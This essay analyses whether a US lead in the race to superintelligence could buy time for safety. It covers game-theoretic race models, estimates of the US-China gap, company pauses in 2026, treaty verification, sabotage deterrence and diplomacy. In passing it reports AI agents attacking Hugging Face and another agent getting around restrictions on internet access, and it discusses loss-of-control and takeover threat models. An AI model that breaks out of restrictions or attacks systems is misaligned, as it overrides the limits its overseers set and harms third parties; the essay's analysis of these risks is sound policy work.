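*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions that AI developers take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking more risk. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

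A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

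The case closest to Aschenbrenner's argument has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call them the US and China, and suppose the US is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. China can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to China, because that is the probability that its AI would work. Letting the US win is worth (1 − e)s. China therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

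s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

In equilibrium, the US chooses a safety level equal to the gap (Δ) divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a gap of 0.2 leads to a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% probability of disaster. A gap of 0.5 would reduce that probability to 50%.

This result supports Aschenbrenner's argument well. The leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, and takes none if it has no lead. Anything that closed the gap, such as the theft of its weights, would therefore also lead it to take none.

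In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity (e) matters as much as the lead. With a gap of 0.2, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, as doubling the gap would. Aschenbrenner writes that the free world's survival is at stake, which implies an enmity close to 1. If his essays persuaded officials in both countries that losing meant destruction, the US would need a longer lead to be just as safe. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and combining projects, while Aschenbrenner would postpone cooperation with China until the US was about to win.

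Their least expected result concerns information. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the teams are safest when neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Suppose both choose the same s, and one considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a loss. But it already wins half the time, and lower safety makes a disaster more likely in those cases, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the reduction at s = μ/(2e). If this figure is above 1, both teams take full precautions.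 Teams that know the race is close are more reckless, because a small cut in safety is then likely to decide it.

Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leader to know how far ahead it is, so the result seems to count against it. The percentages are averages over every possible gap, though, and a leader that knows it is ahead by at least e takes full precautions, which partly answers the objection. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the lead is that large in only a quarter of races. Knowing the gap helps if it is large but makes things worse if it is small, so better intelligence about China might make the US less careful.

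Adding teams usually increases the danger. If no team knows any capability and both μ and e are 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be weak, and only weak teams take risks. But Armstrong and colleagues generally favour encouraging groups to merge, which lends some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the American companies, though the merged project would still have to compete with China.

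The model does not represent calendar time, so it cannot show whether two years is enough. Each team chooses its safety level once, whereas a real leader could slow down, look at the results and change its mind. Precautions also work by definition in the model, because s is the probability that the AI does what its makers want. AI safety researchers dispute the assumption that precautions will work more than any other part of Aschenbrenner's argument.

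### How long the lead is

Aschenbrenner's figure of two years is far longer than most recent estimates. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months, its own guess, because American companies often keep their best models for internal use for a while and Chinese companies tend to publish sooner. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at "several months or more".

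*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". He has a financial interest in how officials see the race, but his range fits the independent estimate.

The lag of open-weight models measures how soon a capability becomes available to everybody, including criminals and small states. It differs from China's lag because a Chinese company can keep its best model private, and companies elsewhere also publish open models. People often confuse the two because many of the best-known open models are Chinese, but a figure for open models should not be used as L in the formula.

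The table below applies the formula to the estimates for China, assuming that T is zero and China keeps up its pace. The last row is a hypothetical case from ChinaTalk, in which Chinese companies cannot learn from American ones.

| Estimate of L, in months | Left after a 6-month delay | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (by public release) | 1 | −5 | −17 |
| 9 (with unreleased models) | 3 | −3 | −15 |
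| 12 (top of Amodei's range) | 6 | 0 | −12 |
| 13.5 (no learning from American models) | 7.5 | 1.5 | −10.5 |

On these figures, the US could take Aschenbrenner's six-month delay and stay ahead of China, though perhaps by only a month. It could delay for a year and stay ahead only if its lead were at the top of the range or it could stop Chinese companies from following so closely. A single successful theft would leave it too little time for even the six-month delay.

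The assumption that China would keep up its pace may be too pessimistic. Chinese companies learn from American models in several ways, the best known of which is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, because Chinese companies also copy proven methods and buy training materials months later at much lower prices. The practice is widespread. In September Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and was aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

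According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of an American lead of about 13 months. IFP bases the 13-month figure on past trends and on the leading American companies having about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. It had little evidence to calibrate the 6.5-month figure, mostly from experiments such as DeepSeek's with its R1 model, so that estimate could be well off.

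If the US held back its models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that longer testing before release would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. In the formula, T would be negative and offset part of D. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American research itself would lose the US a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would fall behind less than one might expect.

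Copying the leader also helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake, because once it catches up there is nobody ahead to copy. But both points are weaker for a rival that has stolen a model good enough to do its own AI research, since that rival would no longer need to follow anyone. American companies have also begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasted, the lead would grow, but a pause would then slow China less.

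Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's, rather than a lead measured in months. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If so, the US could use up its lead and then regain it, gaining about 0.9 months on China in every month of work and recovering from a six-month delay in a little under seven months.

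At that speed the US lead would grow by almost 11 months a year, yet Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. Drafting could explain the difference. If so, the US could not rely on regaining lost time until it stopped the drafting. Parrack also asks what would happen if China pooled its chips, or if export controls failed. His point about deployment is still strong. With similar models on both sides, the country with nine times the computing power could run about nine times as many AI workers, so losing a few months of research would not erase its whole advantage.

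The answer also depends on how the models are used. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, cites data indicating that Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks. These matter more for an intelligence explosion, since they include AI research, but the cheaper models could matter more for industry.

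### The pauses of 2026

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued for the Project partly because he thought competing companies would not slow down for safety on their own. By late 2026, the evidence on this was mixed.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks in August that year and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, the company reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused more training after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months.

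These pauses show that, even without a government project, a private company will stop when its systems misbehave badly enough. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down before anything went wrong, because OpenAI was responding to failures. Parrack uses them to argue that caution may set a developer back less than it seems. If a more cautious company avoids such setbacks, D overstates what it loses, and it might even finish first.

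In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could cause catastrophic damage. He called for slowing down before models became critically dangerous, and believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman agreeing on the need to pace the frontier.

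A year or two is more than the lead Amodei describes. He seems aware of the difficulty. Kumari reports him saying that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead. He wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he also thinks a dangerous swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months, and the wider lead would come too late to allow a pause before then. A pause is easier to reconcile with his figures if Chinese progress slowed along with American progress, either because Chinese projects had less to copy or because China agreed to limits.

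The only step Anthropic took alone in September was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down. Amodei's second step, joint limits by companies in democratic countries, would need an exemption from American competition law. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that companies acting separately cannot use the national lead to slow down for safety. If one company stops and the others continue, the US keeps its lead over China, but the company that stopped no longer builds the most advanced model, and its extra care does not protect anyone from the other companies' systems.

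In November Anthropic did slow down alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News reported the decision in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, no incident caused the delay, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will give up part of its lead by choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

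Outsiders cannot easily verify this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company decides when its own security is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its October share sale. The post accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also quotes Amodei's claim that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That lead was in products, over American competitors. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, a delay in release could have left the American lead over China intact.

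The six weeks may also have delayed dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports a modeled median delay of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic had also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this promise throughout the intelligence explosion would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

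A headline figure therefore should not be used directly as D in the formula. Delaying one training run by six weeks shortens the lead by much less than six weeks, and it also adds much less than six weeks' worth of safety. Lifland's estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but their direction is plausible because researchers who cannot train one large model can still run experiments.

By December 2026, no company had voluntarily given up anything close to six months of progress. Aschenbrenner was right that competition limits what each company can do alone, and Amodei largely concedes this by asking for legislation. But the legislation he wants would leave the companies separate. A state project would also use its lead to slow down for safety only if the President wanted it to. Kumari reports that Donald Trump opposed calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government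 that believed this would probably welcome a longer lead and keep going.

### What the time would buy

The remaining condition is that extra time makes AI safer, and Amodei's September essay partly supports Aschenbrenner on this. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models. By the same reasoning, a month of delay is most useful when the models are closest to superintelligence. That favours saving the lead for the middle of the intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner proposes, although misjudging the rival's progress would also do the most harm then.

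How much time researchers need is a separate question. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Aschenbrenner's account of the strategic situation and credits him with speaking candidly about it, but says he is wrong about whether alignment is tractable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi objects similarly to Amodei's belief that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. TheZvi says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

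Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. Even accounting for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, he does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Nobody can reliably estimate how long this would take, and Aschenbrenner, who expects automated researchers to do much of the alignment work, could reply that a year of their work would be worth ten years of human work. But the same automation would speed up capability research, and the leader would have to check the work of systems it did not yet trust.

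If Lifland is right, neither the leads in the table nor Aschenbrenner's two years would be long enough. Lifland would therefore reverse Aschenbrenner's order. The US would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence whatever the risk, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

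## Whether a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Lifland's plan works only if China would rather slow down together than try to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the race advocates' assumptions and argues that they imply the United States and China should both prefer a joint slowdown. Corin Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, and Futerman is the critic who applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner.

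### The advocates' assumptions

Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. For that to happen, the country's military power would have to grow very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and the new system would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments know about this advantage and act rationally to protect their own survival, which political scientists call defensive realism. The case needs both assumptions, because coming second would be tolerable if superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, and the US would have nobody to race if no other government understood that it did.

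But if China believed all this, it would see a nearly complete American project as the end of its nuclear deterrent. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional missiles, might look less dangerous than permanent inferiority. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

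They reject three ways the US might avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. The US might hide its progress, but power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Better security could keep out the Chinese spies who would help China keep pace, but that would give China more reason to attack.

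History gives some grounds to doubt that China would attack. Soviet spies told Stalin about the Manhattan Project during the war, and he responded by stealing designs and building his own bomb. The US considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as the Soviet Union did in 1969, and both held back. However, the bombs of 1945 could not disarm a great power, whereas Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be able to. The precedents are therefore most reassuring to people who doubt that it could.

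The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but argue that the danger is greater if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. It would have to improve extremely fast to outpace every rival, leaving researchers little time to adapt their methods of control, and competition would divert people and chips from that work. The point about severity follows directly from the assumption, but the point about speed is less certain because automated researchers might accelerate safety research too, as Aschenbrenner hopes.

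Finally, the few people controlling a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the US would have over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance as long as the US remained a liberal democracy. They doubt it would remain one, especially if officials built the system quickly and in secret.

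None of this applies to the view that the United States should have a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman considered dominant in Washington when they wrote. Race advocates could also reply that they accept all three dangers but still want to race because they expect China to build superintelligence anyway.

### Two games

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that cared only about national survival would build superintelligence. The US is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the US holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. By contrast, when the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman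 do not ask governments to be that selfless.

An agreement could change the American decision in this example by cutting the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%. If the US thought the chance of losing control was only 1%, the agreement would have to cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 1%. Optimism about alignment therefore makes cooperation harder to justify, even for a government that wants to cooperate.

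Many people assume that an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. These are their payoffs, with the American one first (their own table fits their explanation only if the column player's comes first):

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
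|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

They describe the prisoner's dilemma only in words, but changing one number in their table produces it. Here racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1. In the trust dilemma, each country does better by racing if the other races and by holding back if the other holds back. This gives two Nash equilibria, one where both race and one where neither does, and both countries much prefer the second.

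Which of the two games describes the race depends on how much a country would gain by winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think the gain would be small because the winner would have to survive a possible war, keep control of its system and remain a democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a long lead could do all three, so he would put the gain much higher.

Even in a trust dilemma, each country needs some confidence in the other. If the probability that China holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p to the US, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

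In general, if R is the payoff when both hold back, W for racing alone, B when both race and A for holding back alone, the US should hold back if

p > (B − A) / [(R − W) + (B − A)], provided that R is larger than W.

The threshold is quite sensitive to the payoffs:

| Payoffs | Confidence the US needs in China |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's | 11% |
| Winning alone worth 8 instead of 2 | 33% |
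| Holding back alone worth −50 instead of 0 | 86% |
| Both changes | 96% |
| Winning alone worth 12 | No level is enough |

The −50 case is the most awkward for Katzke and Futerman. They say that a state under defensive realism treats being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet they score it only one point below a mutual race. That is reasonable if a mutual race would be nearly as disastrous, but a government that feared subjugation far more than a race would want near-proof that China was complying. They also suggest that each country showing it was rational could be enough. This goes too far, because racing is also rational for a country that expects its rival to race.

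### Wrong beliefs about a rival

Much therefore depends on what each government believes about the other, and the US has twice continued a race without a real competitor. One of those races was the Manhattan Project. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany, the supposed rival, was nowhere near building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because he saw no further reason for the work, but hardly anyone followed him. The US tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the government had already built the plants and was still fighting Japan, so it had reasons to continue that didn't depend on a German bomb.

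The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite. American intelligence warned that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs then revealed a much smaller force, and by September 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 25 launchers. The US still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, which had been behind all along, built up its own arsenal.

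These cases are a warning about Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise the US at any time. A government that acts on that assumption may create the rival it feared, and may find it hard to stop after learning that the assumption was wrong. But American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The satellites that disproved the missile gap later helped make arms control possible, because the US and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers without inspectors on the ground.

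### Breaking an AI treaty

Aschenbrenner thinks no amount of verification would make a treaty on superintelligence stable, because well-informed governments would be too tempted to cheat. Katzke and Futerman also assume well-informed governments but reach the opposite conclusion. They disagree partly because Aschenbrenner expects a secret dash to superintelligence, which he calls "breakout" in Situational Awareness, to be easy.

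Besides his comparison with nuclear disarmament, he cites historical research on arms limits agreed during rapid technological change, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which he says made matters less stable. The treaty only partly fits his argument. It held down battleship building for more than a decade, but navies competed in cruisers instead, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

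A treaty is fairly safe from breakout if cheating takes longer to succeed than other countries take to notice and react. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. An AI treaty could do the same by stopping development well short of superintelligence. If it allowed systems that could almost automate AI research, a country that cheated might succeed within months.

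On this reasoning, an early treaty would be more stable than a late one. But Aschenbrenner could point out that a fixed limit on computing power would soon become less effective. At the rate of algorithmic progress he estimates, a training run that takes a million chips today would take about 100,000 in two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

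Katzke and Futerman take their account of verification from political science. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveals military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe add that this problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman would therefore limit a treaty to superintelligence projects, which they expect to need the largest data centres. A country could keep these data centres apart from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors would learn little about those computers.

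That separation looked easier in 2024. Companies are now moving toward automated AI research by improving the models they sell, and they train and run these models in the same kinds of data centres. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), examined ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others require it to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI companies. A third group relies on the chips themselves, for example by tracking their location or having them report how they are used. Satellites can find a large building and help analysts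 estimate its power supply, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. A reliable agreement would probably need inspectors or special hardware, and both take time to arrange.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The threat of attack might restrain countries even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

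Under MAIM, a country that saw a rival close to AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project. It might begin by hacking the project to quietly spoil training runs, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Since each great power could do this to the others, none could expect its bid for a monopoly to succeed. A national AGI project would be an obvious target because of its size, and its sponsors could not count on China to do nothing.

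Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. Katzke and Futerman, who expect roughly the same behaviour, treat a preventive attack as one of the main dangers of a race, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of one could keep the peace if governments managed it carefully.

There are serious objections to relying on this threat:

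- Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is uncertain. AI improves in many small steps, so a government could strike over an ordinary commercial model or wait until it was too late.
- An attack may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran continued to enrich uranium. Engineers can keep copies of model weights at several sites.
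- Countries that expect sabotage will hide and fortify their projects. Aschenbrenner's measures against theft would also make sabotage harder, and would leave rivals less sure about what was happening inside.
- The victim might retaliate, and Aschenbrenner expects the US to threaten to do so with nuclear weapons.

These objections weaken MAIM much more as a policy than as a prediction. A frightened government might attempt sabotage even if it thought the attack would probably fail, so a weak deterrent could still lead to war. Katzke and Futerman's first danger therefore largely remains.

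### Winning first or not building it

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei offered a broader version of the race strategy, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). It would also share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, until even its main adversaries preferred to join.

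An offer to share the benefits of superintelligence answers part of the case against racing. A country that could not win the race, but could share in the benefits without being conquered, would have less reason to attack. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar offer and says the approach has worked before, when the US led the way to a nuclear non-proliferation regime that rested ultimately on American military power.

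The nuclear precedent is weaker than he suggests. The US failed to win agreement on the Baruch Plan even when it had a monopoly on the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal of its own, and the Soviets helped negotiate it. The treaty is good evidence that great powers can jointly restrain other countries, but it offers little evidence on whether a country with a decisive lead could persuade its chief rival to give up.

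Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, replied to Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars*, calling the entente's plan a suicide race. He argued that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, both sides lose as soon as either builds it. He wanted the US and China each to protect itself by adopting safety standards that would stop its own companies from building uncontrollable systems. Both would then have an interest in stopping everyone else from building them.

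Tegmark's proposal requires less trust than Katzke and Futerman's. If a finished superintelligence would destroy its makers along with everyone else, a country gains nothing by joining a race that its rival has started. But this argument depends entirely on his pessimism about controlling superintelligence. A country that put the chance of keeping control at 90% would still face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma.

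Some people who build AI have moved closer to Tegmark's view of control, though not to his remedy. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development. Two months later Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path".

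A government that gave up on superintelligence could still spend heavily on AI. Anthony Aguirre, also of the Future of Life Institute, argues for a programme modelled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. It would develop powerful systems that people could control, for work in fields such as medicine and science. He thinks the main danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, broad ability and the freedom to act on their own, and that developers can get most of the benefits without combining all three.

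Apollo is a well-chosen precedent because the US could win the race to the Moon without threatening the Soviet Union's survival, so the Soviets had no reason to attack the launch site. Keeping the systems within Aguirre's limits would be difficult, because developers can turn a model into an agent ("unhobble" it) fairly easily, and many customers want to buy agents. A public programme would not be enough unless the law also stopped private companies from exceeding those limits.

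### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Recent diplomacy provides some evidence on whether the two countries could agree to such limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally regards American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

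Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both governments. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in September (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, in the state newspaper Global Times, 2026).

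Later that month, after Xi visited the White House, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese statement refers to AI, and neither statement mentions a limit on superintelligence in Katzke and Futerman's sense.

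The incident channel could still stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though neither would learn from it whether the other was racing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chan, the Brookings researcher, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

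In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that none of the written statements included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Public reports do not make clear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month.

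So far the two countries have agreed on matters where neither gives up much power, as was true of most of Sears's successes. Neither has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become or offered to open a data centre to inspectors. Trump said in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA.

The timing partly supports both sides of the argument. The two governments began talking seriously only after a dangerous model had frightened them, which fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that awareness of the danger makes cooperation more attractive. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Aschenbrenner expects well-informed governments to behave this way.

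Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the US-China relationship allows. According to VOA, he said that the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that this belief also makes a Chinese attack less likely for now. If the US gained a large enough lead for the safety margin Aschenbrenner wants, China might stop believing it can catch up.

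## One project or several, and who would control it

Merging the leading American companies is one way to build a lead that long, because a single project could use all of their chips. Aschenbrenner also expects a merged project to be safer than competing companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They think a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure of this, but think nobody should be confident that a merger would be good.

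### What a merger would change

Competing companies have a reason to skimp on safety, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, more teams usually increase the danger. Each extra project also adds a chance that someone will build a system nobody can control, and the other companies' caution would then be little help.

A merged project could apply one rule about when to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. Alignment researchers from different companies could work on the same models without giving away trade secrets, and a President who wanted a halt would have only one project to stop. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), oppose a national project and want governments to prepare for an international halt,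 but they accept in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a national project might make a halt simpler.

Forethought expects a smaller gain, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to seem responsible and try to sell products that behave well. But customers reward only the safety they can see, and a model that is polite to them may still be dangerous when it does AI research. The gain from a merger therefore depends largely on how good regulation would be without one, and Hadshar and Davidson admit that good regulation is hard in such a young field.

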